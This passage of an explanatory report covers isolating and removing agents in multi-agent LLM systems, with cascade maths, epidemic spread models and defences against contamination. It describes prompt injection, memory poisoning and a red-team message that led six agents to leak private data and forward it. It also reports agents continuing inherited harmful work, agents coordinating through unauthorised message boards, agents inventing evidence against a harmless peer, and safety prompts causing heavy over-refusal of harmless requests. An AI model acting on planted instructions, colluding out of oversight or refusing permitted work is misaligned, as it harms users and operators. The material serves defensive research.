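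Cachero separated the two roles of the hubs by leaving them in place but making them fail as soon as one neighbour failed. The average cascade reached 96.5%, compared with 18.7% when the hubs were absent and 0.3% when they were unchanged. A hub that fails easily is much worse than a missing hub because it passes the failure on to all its neighbours.

Removing the hubs also damaged connectivity. The original network needed about 17% of its links to keep a giant component, while the reduced network needed about 78% of its remaining links.

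Both kinds of damage were large only when φ was between about 0.20 and 0.25. At φ = 0.10, where most nodes fail easily, removing the hubs reduced the average cascade from 90.0% to 42.6%, because failures had fewer links to travel along. Above 0.25, cascades stayed below 0.5% with or without the hubs. The effect was also smaller in five recorded networks, including email and file-sharing networks, where the average cascade after the removal was at most about 6%. To predict whether removing hubs will make later failures spread further, an operator needs some idea of how much missing input the agents tolerate.

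### How many agents fail, and where

Liu, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Risk Assessment for Cascading Failures in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Systems*, studied 20 agents, such as robots, that try to agree on a meeting time. Each agent repeatedly moves its proposed time towards its neighbours' proposals, but messages arrive late and random disturbances alter the proposals. An agent fails if its proposal is too far from the group's average. Failed agents remain in the network, so the calculations apply to faulty agents rather than removed ones.

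For each of the other agents, Liu and colleagues calculated the average deviation in the worst 10% of outcomes, given the failures so far. They turned this into a risk score and compared several graphs:

| Graph | Where one failure raises the risk | Effect of more failures | Effect of position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Path | Mostly near the failed agent | The area at risk widens | Failures close together create one large area of risk; failures far apart create several smaller ones |
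| Cycle | Near the failed agent, equally on both sides | The area at risk widens | As in the path; links to more neighbours spread the risk more evenly |
| Star | The same for every remaining leaf, but different for the hub | Depends on the number of failed leaves | Which leaves fail makes no difference, but failure of the hub does |
| Complete | The same for every remaining agent | The same for every remaining agent | None |

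In the complete graph, the effect of the number of failures is easy to calculate. Deviations from an average must add up to zero. If m of the n agents are each too late by an amount y, the others are too early by an average of

my / (n − m)

An agent in this study fails when it deviates by more than 4. If one agent is at that limit, the other 19 deviate by an average of 4/19 = 0.21 in the opposite direction. If seven agents are at the limit, the other 13 deviate by an average of 28/13 = 2.15, more than half the limit. Removing the seven agents would eliminate this part of the risk, since they would no longer count towards the average.

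Liu and colleagues report that the hub of a star faces the highest risk, but their formulas suggest that when a leaf fails, the hub is at lower risk than the other leaves. With the study's settings, one leaf at the limit shifts the expected position of the other leaves by 0.22 and the hub's by only 0.03. The hub also fluctuates less because it responds to all the leaves, whose random errors largely cancel out.

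Adding links didn't always reduce the risk. Because messages arrive late, tighter coupling can make the agents' errors more strongly correlated and increase the danger near a failure. These agents repeatedly average a number, so the result is more relevant to robots and control systems than to a team that writes software.

### Waiting, retrying and guessing

A language-model agent that doesn't receive an expected message can wait, ask again, or carry on without it. Any of these responses can turn one missing agent into several failures. The closest measurements come from the lost-message tests in *When Messages Go Wrong*, where the work often recovered if the missing result was sent again, but not if it never arrived. The rest of the argument is inferred from how such systems work.

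Removing one agent can make a second one fail if the remaining agents' time limits don't fit together. Suppose the orchestrator in the online-shop team gives the coder ten minutes to finish, and the coder waits up to ten minutes for the researcher's notes before starting without them. If the operator has removed the researcher, both limits expire at about the same time, and the orchestrator marks the coder as failed just as the coder is ready to start. The orchestrator's limit needs to cover both the coder's wait and the time to write the program.

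Without time limits, the team can reach a deadlock, in which agents wait for one another in a loop. For example, the coder may be waiting for a test report before changing the program, while the tester is waiting for the changed program before running another test. Normally the orchestrator tells one of them to go first, so removing it can leave both waiting indefinitely. A removed agent may also have locked a shared file that the others need. They then have to wait until the lock expires or an operator clears it.

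Retries can multiply along a chain of agents. Suppose an orchestrator asks a coder for a program, the coder asks a search agent for information, and the search agent calls a tool that no longer responds. If each of them tries four times before giving up, a single task produces 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 calls to the tool. If the tool is overloaded instead of missing, those calls help keep it overloaded.

Retries can also make a small backlog much worse. In the earlier example, nine agents could finish 990 tasks an hour while 1,000 arrived. Suppose the delays become so long that the orchestrator sends every task twice, and the agents work on both copies. They now receive 2,000 tasks an hour, and the 990 they complete include only 495 different ones. Bringing back the tenth agent raises their capacity to only 1,100 an hour, so the overload continues. It ends only if the orchestrator stops sending copies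 or the agents discard any task whose identifier they have already seen.

An agent that guesses avoids the delay but may introduce an error. Reid and colleagues warn that an agent that receives an ambiguous message may invent the missing details. By the same reasoning, if the researcher is absent, the coder may make up the documentation for the exchange-rate service. The researcher's absence has then made the coder faulty, and the made-up documentation is harder to notice than a missing reply.

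Reid and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how such an error could spread. A forecasting agent at a manufacturer misreads a demand of 10,500 units as 105,000. One agent then orders materials for the larger number, another reorganises the factory, and a third books trucks and warehouses. If the forecast were missing and an agent made one up, the damage could be the same. To prevent this, a program could check that each required input exists before the next agent starts, and report an error if it doesn't.

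### Shared models and providers

Agents that never exchange messages can still fail at the same moment if they use the same provider, which makes redundancy much less useful than it seems. Suppose two agents can do the same job and each is unavailable 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both are unavailable at once for 0.01² = 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year.

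Now suppose that a tenth of each agent's downtime comes from a provider they share. The provider is down for 0.1% of the time, and separate faults account for about 0.9% per agent. Both agents are unavailable for about

0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108

of the time, or 9.5 hours a year. Adding a third agent helps little if it depends on the same provider:

| Share of each agent's downtime caused by the provider | Time with both of two agents down | Time with all of three agents down |
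| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53 minutes a year | 32 seconds a year |
| A tenth | 9.5 hours a year | 8.8 hours a year |
| All | 88 hours a year | 88 hours a year |

These figures are illustrative, not measured outage rates. In one small real case, the server error in the chemical test by Tunctürk and colleagues stopped only one of the three models from voting. If all three had relied on the failed service, there would have been no votes.

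The common cause can also be an input that every agent handles badly. Reid and colleagues call this "monoculture collapse" and give the hypothetical example of five fraud-detection agents built on the same model. Criminals find a pattern of wording that the model misclassifies, so all five agents approve the transactions, and their agreement makes the result look reliable. Using different models reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, because many models have similar designs.

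Replacing an agent does little good if the fault is in something its replacement also uses. A new agent on the same model may fail on the same input, and a restarted agent still can't work while its provider is down. Before replacing several agents that have failed together, an operator should check which models, providers, tools and credentials they have in common. Shared credentials can also turn a deliberate removal into a common-cause failure. If ten agents use one access key, cancelling it to stop one of them stops all ten.

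Switching to another provider avoids this if the other provider has enough spare capacity. If many organisations choose the same backup, an outage at one provider can overload the next. Under the equal-sharing formula, if one of three equally sized providers with equal traffic fails, the other two each need spare capacity equal to 50% of their normal load. With two providers, the remaining one needs 100%.

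## When does isolating agents stop harmful behaviour from spreading?

Harmful behaviour can pass from one agent to the next through ordinary messages. Isolation stops the spread if each affected agent passes the behaviour to fewer than one other agent, on average, before the operator isolates that agent. This depends mostly on how quickly the operator notices affected agents and whether isolation closes every channel they can use. The evidence comes from calculations and from experiments on faulty agents, mostly in small teams.

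### The reproduction number

Suppose an affected agent passes a behaviour on to other agents at a rate of β per hour. It corrects itself at a rate of γ per hour, and the operator isolates it at a rate of q per hour. It therefore spreads the behaviour for an average of 1/(γ + q) hours. The average number of agents it passes the behaviour to is the reproduction number:

reproduction number = β / (γ + q)

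If each affected agent passes the behaviour on to more than one other agent on average, the number of affected agents tends to grow until few unaffected ones are left, but if the average is below one, the spread dies out.

With β = 2 and γ = 0.5, the reproduction number without isolation is 2/0.5 = 4. It falls below 1 only if q is more than 1.5 per hour, which means agents must be isolated within 40 minutes on average. The 40-minute figure assumes that isolation times vary and that agents facing a long wait often correct themselves before they are isolated. If every isolation took exactly the same time, the limit would be about 35 minutes.

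When the reproduction number r is below 1, the first affected agent spreads the behaviour to r others on average, those spread it to r² more, and so on. The average total, including the first agent, is 1/(1 − r).

| Average time to isolation | Reproduction number | Average total affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 minutes | 0.57 | 2.3 |
| 30 minutes | 0.80 | 5 |
| 38 minutes | 0.96 | 26 |
| 60 minutes | 1.33 | No limit in a very large network |
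| Never | 4 | No limit in a very large network |

Being just under the limit is not very safe. Isolating agents after 30 minutes instead of 38 cuts the average total from 26 to 5.

Spread can also die out by luck when the reproduction number, r, is above 1. In this model, the chance that spread from one agent dies out this way is 1/r, or 75% when isolation takes an hour. Three incidents in a row would end without a large outbreak 42% of the time, and an operator who saw this might wrongly conclude that isolating agents within an hour was fast enough.

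The model assumes a large network in which any agent can contact any other. In a team of six, the behaviour soon has no new agents to spread to, and its spread also depends on which agents can contact each other.

### Noticing usually takes longer than stopping

The time to isolation includes the time to notice a problem and the time to act on it. Cutting an agent's links may take seconds, but a change in its behaviour can go unnoticed for hours.

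Suppose it takes 38 minutes to notice an affected agent and 2 minutes to isolate it. Halving the time to notice saves 19 minutes and lowers the reproduction number to about 0.6, while halving the time to isolate saves one minute and leaves the reproduction number close to 1.

Starting late also lets the behaviour reach more agents. Without isolation, the number of affected agents in the example doubles about every 28 minutes. If the operator notices nothing for three hours, about 90 agents are affected. Suppose the operator then begins isolating agents after 30 minutes on average. The behaviour will reach about 360 more agents before it dies out. If the operator had started after one hour, when four or five agents were affected, it would have reached about 18 more.

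The operator may never notice some affected agents. In the example, an agent that the operator misses passes the behaviour to four others before it corrects itself. If the operator misses 10% of affected agents, it must isolate the rest within 24 minutes instead of 40. If it misses more than a quarter, the reproduction number stays above 1 even if it isolates the rest instantly.

Isolating agents before diagnosing the problem can save time. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that harmful behaviour can spread through several agents faster than people can respond manually. But it argues that measures such as quarantine, dividing up the network and turning off automatic forwarding can stop the spread even when nobody fully understands what triggered it.

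### How readily agents continue harmful work

The rate β is how often an affected agent contacts others, multiplied by the chance that each contact adopts its behaviour. Four contacts an hour with a 50% chance of adoption give β = 2. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, examines the chance of adoption. Reports of OpenAI agents coordinating through unauthorised message boards, including during the Hugging Face attack, prompted the study.

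They divide collective failure into mutation, contagion and recovery. Mutation means that an agent starts a harmful behaviour without getting it from another agent. Even if this is rare, a large system gives it many chances to happen. If the probability is p per decision, the chance of at least one case in M independent decisions is

1 − (1 − p)ᴹ

With p at 1 in 10,000, the chance is 63% after 10,000 decisions. Contagion and recovery then determine how far the behaviour spreads.

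In their formal model, an agent working on a task is susceptible, exposed, infected or recovered. An exposed agent has received harmful material but not yet acted on it. The recovered group includes agents that an operator has quarantined or reset, so the model's γ covers both γ and q in the formula above. A growing recovered group therefore doesn't show that agents are correcting themselves. Recovery gives no lasting immunity, so a reset agent can pick up the behaviour again.

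The model allows for systems that mix AI models. Such a system can spread a behaviour that neither AI model would spread alone, so testing each one separately would miss the spread. Suppose each affected agent on model A passes a behaviour to 0.5 agents on A and 2 on B, while each affected agent on B passes it to 0.5 on A and 0.5 on B. In a network with only A or only B, the reproduction number would be 0.5. In a mixed network that starts with one affected agent on A and two on B, those three pass the behaviour to an average of 1.5 agents on A and 3 on B, so each generation is 1.5 times as large as the last.

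The experiment tested what agents do when they inherit harmful work, using 20 scenarios in areas such as software releases, medical privacy and refunds. In each scenario, the agent could inspect the situation, take a harmful action or take a safe one. The researchers compared three conditions: a legitimate task, a direct request to do something harmful, and a work history that ended just before the harmful action, with an instruction to continue. A Qwen model modified to refuse less had written these histories. The researchers counted only harmful actions that the tested agent then carried out.

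| Model | Legitimate task | Direct harmful request | Inherited harmful history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Agents rarely caused harm on legitimate tasks (0 to 5%) but often did after inheriting a harmful history (40 to 95%). Three of the four models were much more likely to cause harm when they inherited the work than when they were asked directly. For the fourth, Qwen, the difference was a single scenario, which is too small to mean much. An agent that usually refuses harmful requests may therefore still continue another agent's harmful work.

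The researchers also gave two of the models only part of the history. GLM-5.3-Flash caused harm in 6 of the 22 runs in which the history ended with a complete tool call, and in none of the 38 in which it broke off in the middle of text or reasoning. This suggests that operators should cancel an agent's pending actions when they isolate it, especially if another agent will take over. DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused no harm in its 60 runs with partial histories, but this doesn't show that it recovered, because it timed out in 22 and left the other 38 unresolved.

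These results support only part of the epidemic explanation. The harmful histories were synthetic, and each test covered a single handover, so the experiments included no chain of infection. Each model also ran each scenario only once per condition. Zero harmful actions in 20 legitimate tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, so this result gives little evidence about how often harmful behaviour starts. The study doesn't estimate contact or recovery rates, so its percentages can't be converted into a reproduction number.

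Wu and colleagues recommend containing an incident by suspending an affected agent's outgoing messages, revoking permission for its pending actions, and quarantining or resetting it. They also recommend that the agent have no control over the logs or the power to intervene. They didn't test these measures.

### Channels that isolation can miss

Cutting an agent's links doesn't isolate it if it can still reach other agents through a shared network, folder or online service, which the designers may never have intended as a channel.

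Wu and colleagues looked for such channels in 14 public setups for testing agents, where each test run is meant to be independent. In one default setup, they could pass test data between two supposedly separate environments. Turning off the receiving environment's network access stopped the transfer. The same kind of transfer failed in another setup, which gave each run its own network. The study did not show that agents find or use these channels on their own.

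A small hidden channel can make isolation much less effective. Suppose that, in the earlier example, a fifth of the spread (0.4 of the 2 agents per hour) goes through a channel that the operator doesn't know about. The operator cuts the declared links but leaves the agent running, so it keeps spreading the behaviour through the hidden channel until it corrects itself. The reproduction number becomes

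(2 + 0.8q) / (0.5 + q)

The 0.8 is the number of agents that an isolated agent still reaches, at 0.4 per hour for an average of two hours. To bring the reproduction number below 1, agents now have to be isolated within 8 minutes instead of 40. If the hidden channel carried a quarter of the spread or more, even immediate isolation would not bring the number below 1.

Pausing the agent's process as well as cutting its links avoids this problem, although files it has already shared can still reach other agents. An operator who needs to keep the agent running for inspection should first check that test data written in its environment can't be read from other environments. Wu and colleagues recommend checking consecutive runs as well as simultaneous ones, because stored files can connect consecutive runs too.

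### Cutting links, expelling agents and replacing them

*Agent Smith* (2024) showed early on that harmful behaviour could spread between agents. As Wu and colleagues describe it, an image planted in one agent's memory spread through a simulated population as the agents interacted in pairs. Later work has tested ways to stop such spread.

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that cuts links between agents automatically. After each round of discussion, a small neural network uses the agents' messages and the links between them to flag suspicious agents. The system then cuts the flagged agents' outgoing links. These agents can still read what others write, so this is milder than a full quarantine.

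In a team of DeepSeek-V3 agents connected in a star, the share giving wrong or malicious answers rose from 7% to 46% over three rounds of exam questions while some agents spread misinformation. With the defence, it stayed at 7%. The neural network, trained on teams of eight agents, also worked in larger ones. In teams of 20 to 80 agents, 23 to 51% of agents gave wrong or malicious answers after three rounds without the defence, and 0 to 12% with it.

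The defence didn't always help. When the attack came through tools and the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the share was 3 to 8 points higher with the defence than without it in all four layouts. The paper doesn't explain why. The defence may have flagged sound agents by mistake and cut off answers that would have corrected the others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out that some agents have already been misled by the time the defence identifies an attacker.

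Those misled agents can keep the behaviour going. *INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared treating only the attackers who started the spread with treating the misled agents too. By the third round, attacks on agents' memories succeeded 11% more often when the misled agents went untreated, and attacks through tools succeeded 30% more often. Removing only the original source may therefore not stop the spread.

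Their own system replaces each suspected attacker with a copy of the agent it considers least suspicious, and keeps the attacker's links for the copy. For misled agents, it leaves the agent in place and uses a language model to remove harmful content from its replies. They compared this with *G-Safeguard* and with AgentXposed, an existing system that can either try to redirect a suspected agent or expel it. These are the attack success rates after three rounds with GPT-4o mini, where lower is better:

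| Attack | No defence | AgentXposed, redirecting | AgentXposed, expelling | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading prompts, common-sense questions | 59.3% | 55.3% | 49.0% | 31.7% | 23.3% |
| Misleading prompts, exam questions | 41.0% | 42.0% | 40.7% | 17.5% | 15.0% |
| Misleading prompts, school maths | 18.0% | 26.7% | 35.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Tools | 67.5% | 49.0% | 50.3% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
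| Memory | 38.3% | 27.0% | 25.3% | 18.0% | 6.1% |

Expelling an agent is the closest of these remedies to removal, and it helped surprisingly little. It beat redirection on three of the five attacks but did worse on the other two, and on school maths it was worse than no defence. AgentXposed performed poorly with either remedy, possibly because it often picked the wrong agents. INFA-Guard's better results don't prove that replacement beats expulsion, because the systems also differ in how they find suspects.

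Operators can find affected agents sooner by checking which agents a known affected one has exchanged messages with. Zhou, Lu and colleagues note that a misled agent is likely to have an attacker or another misled agent among its neighbours, and their detector uses this. Tracing contacts works only if the communication graph includes every channel, since a shared folder missing from the graph could hide the source.

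### Making agents more resistant

An operator can make agents less likely to adopt a harmful behaviour, which lowers β, instead of isolating them faster. If some agents are fully resistant and the rest are as vulnerable as before, the reproduction number falls in proportion to the share of vulnerable agents. In the example, the reproduction number is 4 without isolation, so more than 75% of agents would have to be resistant to stop the spread. If the operator also isolates affected agents after an hour on average, which is too slow to stop the spread on its own, the resistant share only has to exceed 25%.

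In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) tested two ways to make agents resist malicious instructions. They simulated a chemistry lab run by seven agents and sent one of them a malicious instruction meant to cause an explosion. They gave some teams extra safety instructions and others a "vaccine", a false memory of having safely handled a different malicious request. Each defence had a passive version, which encouraged agents to refuse, and an active version, which also encouraged them to warn others.

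The researchers tested cooperation separately by giving agents requests that were unusual but harmless. The table shows averages over five OpenAI models, all now old:

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

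Safety instructions made the teams safer but much less cooperative. With one version of GPT-4o, active instructions prevented every explosion but cut the share of harmless requests that agents accepted from 91.7% to 16.7%. The active vaccine cut the share of runs with an explosion from 23.3% to 10% without reducing cooperation on average.

The results varied between models, so an operator can't assume that a defence that works with one model will work with another. With GPT-4o mini, half the runs ended in an explosion with or without the passive vaccine. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, both kinds of safety instructions made explosions more common.

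The study covered one kind of lab and one kind of attack, and accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of cooperation.

Peigné and colleagues also found that agents mostly passed on the malicious instruction in their own words. A filter that blocks only exact copies of a known harmful message would therefore miss most of the spread.

### A test on a live network

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on an internal platform with more than 100 agents. Each agent acted for a person and could post in forums, send messages and trade. The agents had been running for weeks, so they had longer histories than agents in most experiments.

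In one test, the researchers sent a single agent a message with instructions to reveal private data and forward the message to another agent. All six agents in the test group received the message and complied. It then returned to the first agent and kept circulating. The episode lasted more than twelve minutes and used over 100 language model calls. It ended only when the agents reached their action limits.

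Each agent forwarded the message to one other, so the reproduction number was about 1, and the message kept spreading, but not explosively. A response after 40 minutes would have been too late to make any difference, because the message had reached every agent in the group well before then.

Microsoft Research proposes, but did not test, quarantine for suspected outbreaks and limits on how fast messages can spread and how many times agents can forward them. A limit of three forwards would have kept the message from reaching all six agents if the platform counted the forwards. If the count were part of the message, an agent could lose it by rewriting the text. In another test, an agent turned a short request into its own questionnaire, which no longer showed who had made the original request.

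Some resistance to attacks also spread. One agent wrote a popular post about privacy, and other agents later used similar language when they refused attacks that had worked before. This suggests that isolating an agent could leave the others more vulnerable to attacks if that agent had been warning them. The researchers didn't test this by removing any agents.

### The cost of false alarms

Isolation also affects harmless agents, because no detector is perfect. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 agents are harmful, and that a detector catches 90% of harmful agents but also flags 5% of harmless ones. The operator isolates 9 harmful agents, misses one, and isolates about 50 harmless ones, so only about 15% of the isolated agents are harmful.

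Isolating every agent the detector flags may still be worthwhile. There are about 5.5 false alarms for each harmful agent caught, so it makes sense if missing a harmful agent does more than 5.5 times as much harm as isolating a harmless one. Quarantine limits the harm from a false alarm because the operator can reverse it. If the agents share their work equally, the remaining ones also need about 6% spare capacity to take over from the 59 that are isolated.

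Checking more often catches harmful agents sooner but produces more false alarms. If each check independently flags 5% of harmless agents, ten checks will flag about 40% of them at least once.

Requiring a second, independent check with the same error rates would reduce the isolated group to about 8 harmful agents and 2 or 3 harmless ones, so 77% would be harmful. But together the two checks catch only 81% of harmful agents. In the epidemic example, an operator who misses 19% of affected agents would have to isolate the rest within about 10 minutes, compared with 24 minutes for one who misses 10%. Waiting for the second check also uses up some of that time. It is better to quarantine agents after the first alarm and use the second check to decide which to release, though this would still release about one of the nine harmful agents.

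Tests in small teams can make a detector look more useful than it would be in a large network. One attacker in a team of eight is 12.5% of the agents, compared with 1% in the example network of 1,000. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report that their system identified attackers with more than 80% accuracy in teams of agents with different roles. In the example network, a detector that correctly classified 80% of harmful agents and 80% of harmless ones would isolate 8 harmful agents and 198 harmless ones.

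Some systems have agents monitor one another. *Resilience in Ambient Multi-Agent LLMs via Decentralized Bio-Autonomic Control* (Darabi, Naik and colleagues) tested a system in which each agent scored how far it trusted the others and regularly averaged its scores with those of a randomly chosen peer. The agents correctly identified a malicious agent in 94% of runs, compared with 73% when they relied only on their own experience and 18% without trust scores. The paper gives no false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how many harmless agents the system would also isolate.

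Agents can also spread false accusations. In another of Microsoft's tests, the researchers manipulated one agent into posting that a harmless agent was behaving suspiciously, and nudged a few others to support the claim. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of these agents invented further evidence. One agent that objected got more downvotes than upvotes. If the platform had isolated agents based on such reports, it would have removed a harmless agent and left the manipulated one running. An operator should check the accused agent's own messages and actions before treating other agents' reports as evidence.

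## What does a removed agent leave behind?

Isolating a faulty agent stops it from sending anything new, but the other agents may already be using what it sent. Some of that material is faulty, and some is work the team needs. Deleting all of it would remove the useful work too, so the operator has to find out what came from the agent and which parts are bad.

Suppose the operator shuts down the researcher in the online-shop team after it has read the web page with the planted instruction. By then, the researcher has asked a search agent to compare the fees of other exchange-rate services and given that agent access to the shop's account.

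| What remains | Work the others may need | Possible harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages in other agents' contexts | Answers to the coder's questions | The instruction to install the malicious package |
| Entries in shared memory | The service's usage limits | A note recommending the package, which agents may retrieve in later projects |
| Files and code | Documentation and sample code | The package's name, copied into the program |
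| Delegated subtasks | The fee comparison | Work based on the planted page, or a result that no agent is waiting for |
| Permissions it granted | The search agent's access to the account | Access that no agent or person now supervises |
| Copies and scheduled restarts | A weekly update of the notes | A timer that starts the same agent again with the same notes |

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) adds summaries, search indexes, stored skills and cached plans to the list. A summary can repeat the planted instruction in different words, so searching for the original text won't find it.

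A removed agent's tools can also stay in use. Agents usually call a tool by name, and a shared registry determines which program runs. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that registers a date-formatting tool and sets it to put the year first. A second agent later calls the tool by name, expects the month first, and misreads the dates. The registration lasts until someone cancels it, and an ordinary log records only a successful tool call.

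### Contamination along a chain of four agents

Wang also measured how far contamination spreads from a single agent. A planner, an executor, a specialist and a validator worked in a chain, all running on GPT-4o mini with separate instructions and contexts. Only the planner received planted content, such as a false fact or an instruction to favour one programming language. Another model judged whether each agent's output reflected the planted content.

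The experiment had 300 runs, 100 of them without any checks between agents. In those 100, the share of contaminated outputs nearly doubled along the chain:

| Planner | Executor | Specialist | Validator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 47% | 72% | 75% |

The planner's output was contaminated in 40 runs, and in 39 of them all three later agents were contaminated too. In at least 35 other runs, the final output was contaminated even though the planner's output appeared clean, so an operator who inspected only the planner's output would have missed the contamination. Some of these cases may be false alarms, though, because every run included planted content and the judge's error rate on untouched chains was not measured.

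The other 200 runs had a check at every handover. One kind compared the work with reference outputs from before the contamination, and the other looked for unusual behaviour. Wang reports these results only for the chain as a whole:

| Check | Final output contaminated | At least one agent contaminated | All four contaminated | Average number of contaminated agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
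| None | 75% | 78% | 39% | 2.34 |
| Comparison with references | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0.74 |
| Unusual behaviour | 4% | 60% | 0% | 0.72 |

The checks mostly stopped contamination from spreading, but an agent was still contaminated in 60% of runs. The 0% figure is a best case because operators rarely have clean reference outputs for new work.

The planner in this experiment was faulty, not removed. But it had finished its work before the executor started, so shutting it down then would probably not have changed the later figures.

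### Repairing the source and replaying the rest

The repair in *PropGuard* depends on finding where the contamination began. The procedure has seven steps.

1. The system builds a graph with a separate node for each agent in each round. Links connect an agent to itself in the next round, and to any agent that used its message in the next round.
2. A small neural network scores the agents' responses and selects the three most suspicious nodes.
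3. Starting from each of these, an "inspector" model explores neighbouring nodes one at a time. It reads their messages, memory and tool results, and decides when to stop.
4. A language model judges whether each node in the explored region is harmful and, if so, whether the problem came from a message, a tool, the memory or the agent itself.
5. The system treats a harmful node as a source if no other harmful node leads to it.
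6. It repairs each source in a way that suits the problem, such as by suppressing a planted instruction.
7. It replays every later step that the source could have affected, in the original order.

In one example, three of eight agents argued for a wrong answer to a question about logical fallacies. The other five started with the right answer, but all eight ended up with the wrong one. After the system repaired the three sources of the error and replayed the later steps, the team answered correctly.

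The paper compares this method with two systems that remove suspects. AgentXposed expels them, and GUARDIAN drops them from later rounds. These are the shares of agents compromised after three rounds in a randomly wired team:

| Attack | No defence | AgentXposed | GUARDIAN | PropGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading prompts, common-sense questions | 44.7% | 59.7% | 31.0% | 18.3% |
| Misleading prompts, exam questions | 44.3% | 48.3% | 23.0% | 12.3% |
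| Misleading prompts, maths | 26.7% | 36.3% | 20.3% | 6.0% |
| Tools | 48.3% | 46.7% | 22.3% | 7.3% |
| Memory | 45.7% | 35.0% | 17.7% | 7.7% |

Both rivals remove agents, but GUARDIAN did much better than AgentXposed, so finding the right agents seems to matter a great deal. That also makes it hard to tell how much of PropGuard's lead comes from repair. A fairer test kept its method of finding sources and replaced repair with direct pruning, which cuts out the contamination and doesn't replace it. The next table shows how often the team as a whole withstood the attack:

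| Attack | No defence | Pruning | Repair and replay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading prompts, common-sense questions | 55.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Tools | 51.7% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Memory | 53.3% | 85.0% | 93.3% |

Pruning alone produced more than three-quarters of the improvement. The percentages are consistent with a test of 60 tasks per attack. If so, repair saved only four to six more tasks than pruning did. Repair was better in all three comparisons, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

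Repair also makes false alarms less harmful. In one memory attack, the three most suspicious nodes all belonged to innocent agents that the attackers had influenced. The inspector still traced the contamination to all the attackers, but it also blamed one innocent agent. That agent only had to write its answer again, whereas expelling it would have left the team with one fewer member.

A repair needs correct information to replace what was wrong. *MemLineage* (2026) describes a small proof of concept in which a planted to-do item changed the recipient of a bank payment. The system corrected and retried the payment when a trusted bill listed the right recipient, but refused to pay when the only evidence came from outside sources.

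### Deleting last

An agent's lineage is the record of what it read, what it produced and what other agents made from its work. Chen and colleagues recommend capturing the lineage and quarantining suspect material before deleting anything, because deletion can destroy the evidence needed to find copies. In practice, an operator could follow this order:

1. Record which agents used the removed agent's messages and files, what they produced from them, and which tasks and permissions it passed on.
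2. Quarantine the suspect material so that agents can't retrieve it but investigators can.
3. Redo the affected work, then delete the bad material and its copies.
4. Test whether the removed agent's influence survives.

If harm is still spreading, the operator can cut the agent's links before completing the record, since this doesn't delete anything.

Good lineage can save a lot of work. Suppose five agents opened the researcher's notes, in which everything is correct except the name of the package. The coder put the package in the program, and a deployment agent added it to the server's set-up file. A help-page writer took only the list of currencies, a budgeting agent took only the price, and a legal agent took only the terms of use. Since those parts were correct, only the coder's and the deployment agent's outputs need redoing.

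The tester never opened the notes, but it tested the coder's program and has to run its tests again. A log of who opened the file would therefore miss the tester, and it would flag three agents whose work is fine. The operator also has to check which agents used the affected agents' outputs.

If each output takes 20 minutes to redo, redoing all five takes 100 minutes and redoing two takes 40. Checking the five outputs first is worthwhile if it takes less than 60 minutes in total, or 12 minutes each. More generally, if k of n outputs need redoing, checking saves time when

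h < c(1 − k/n)

where h is the time to check an output and c is the time to redo one. Checking is less useful when most of the outputs are affected.

This assumes the operator knows which line is bad. If the researcher may also have altered the price or the terms of use, someone has to check those before keeping the other three outputs. Redoing work also doesn't reverse its effects outside the team. If the package has already run on the live server, the operator needs to uninstall it and replace any passwords it could have read.

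### Testing whether the influence survives

A single test straight after the clean-up can miss contamination that appears later. Wang planted four kinds of content in conversations with three models, with five conversations for each combination. In three of the 12 combinations, the behaviour was absent immediately after the planting but present in all five conversations 20 turns later.

Some kinds of content also last longer than others. In a separate test with Llama-3.1-8B, planted preferences and instructions still affected all ten conversations after ten turns, while a planted sign-off went from affecting nine conversations to affecting one. The model rejected a false fact that contradicted what it had learned in training, but two of the three models in the longer test came to accept one.

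Asking the remaining agents to check themselves is unreliable. When Wang told models to verify their answers in the same conversation as the planted content, contamination fell from 100% to 55% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, stayed at 75% for GPT-4o mini, and rose from 70% to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4. That rise is two answers out of 20, so it may be due to chance.

A separate call to the model, without the contaminated conversation, worked better. It reduced contamination in all eight models tested, but by less than 40% in half of them. An operator could use such a call as a first check, but passing that check isn't good evidence that an agent is clean.

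There is much less research on recovery than on attacks. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found only 27 with any rollback mechanism, and none that reported how often recovery from corruption succeeded or what resources it required. Chen and colleagues compared 12 groups of safety tests. Ten directly tested whether harmful material led to visible unsafe behaviour, but none directly tested rollback, and only two partly tested it.

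### Work that disappears with the agent

Removal can also destroy information that the agent never wrote down. Suppose the coder has tried two ways to connect to the exchange-rate service, found that neither works, and started on a third. Its files contain only the unfinished third version, so a replacement that reads them will find no record of the two failures and may repeat them.

Before a planned removal, the operator can have the agent write a handover note that lists finished work, failed attempts, open questions and tasks it has given to others. This is riskier with a faulty agent, because the note can pass on the fault. The operator could quarantine the agent while it writes the note, then check the note against the logs before giving it to a replacement.

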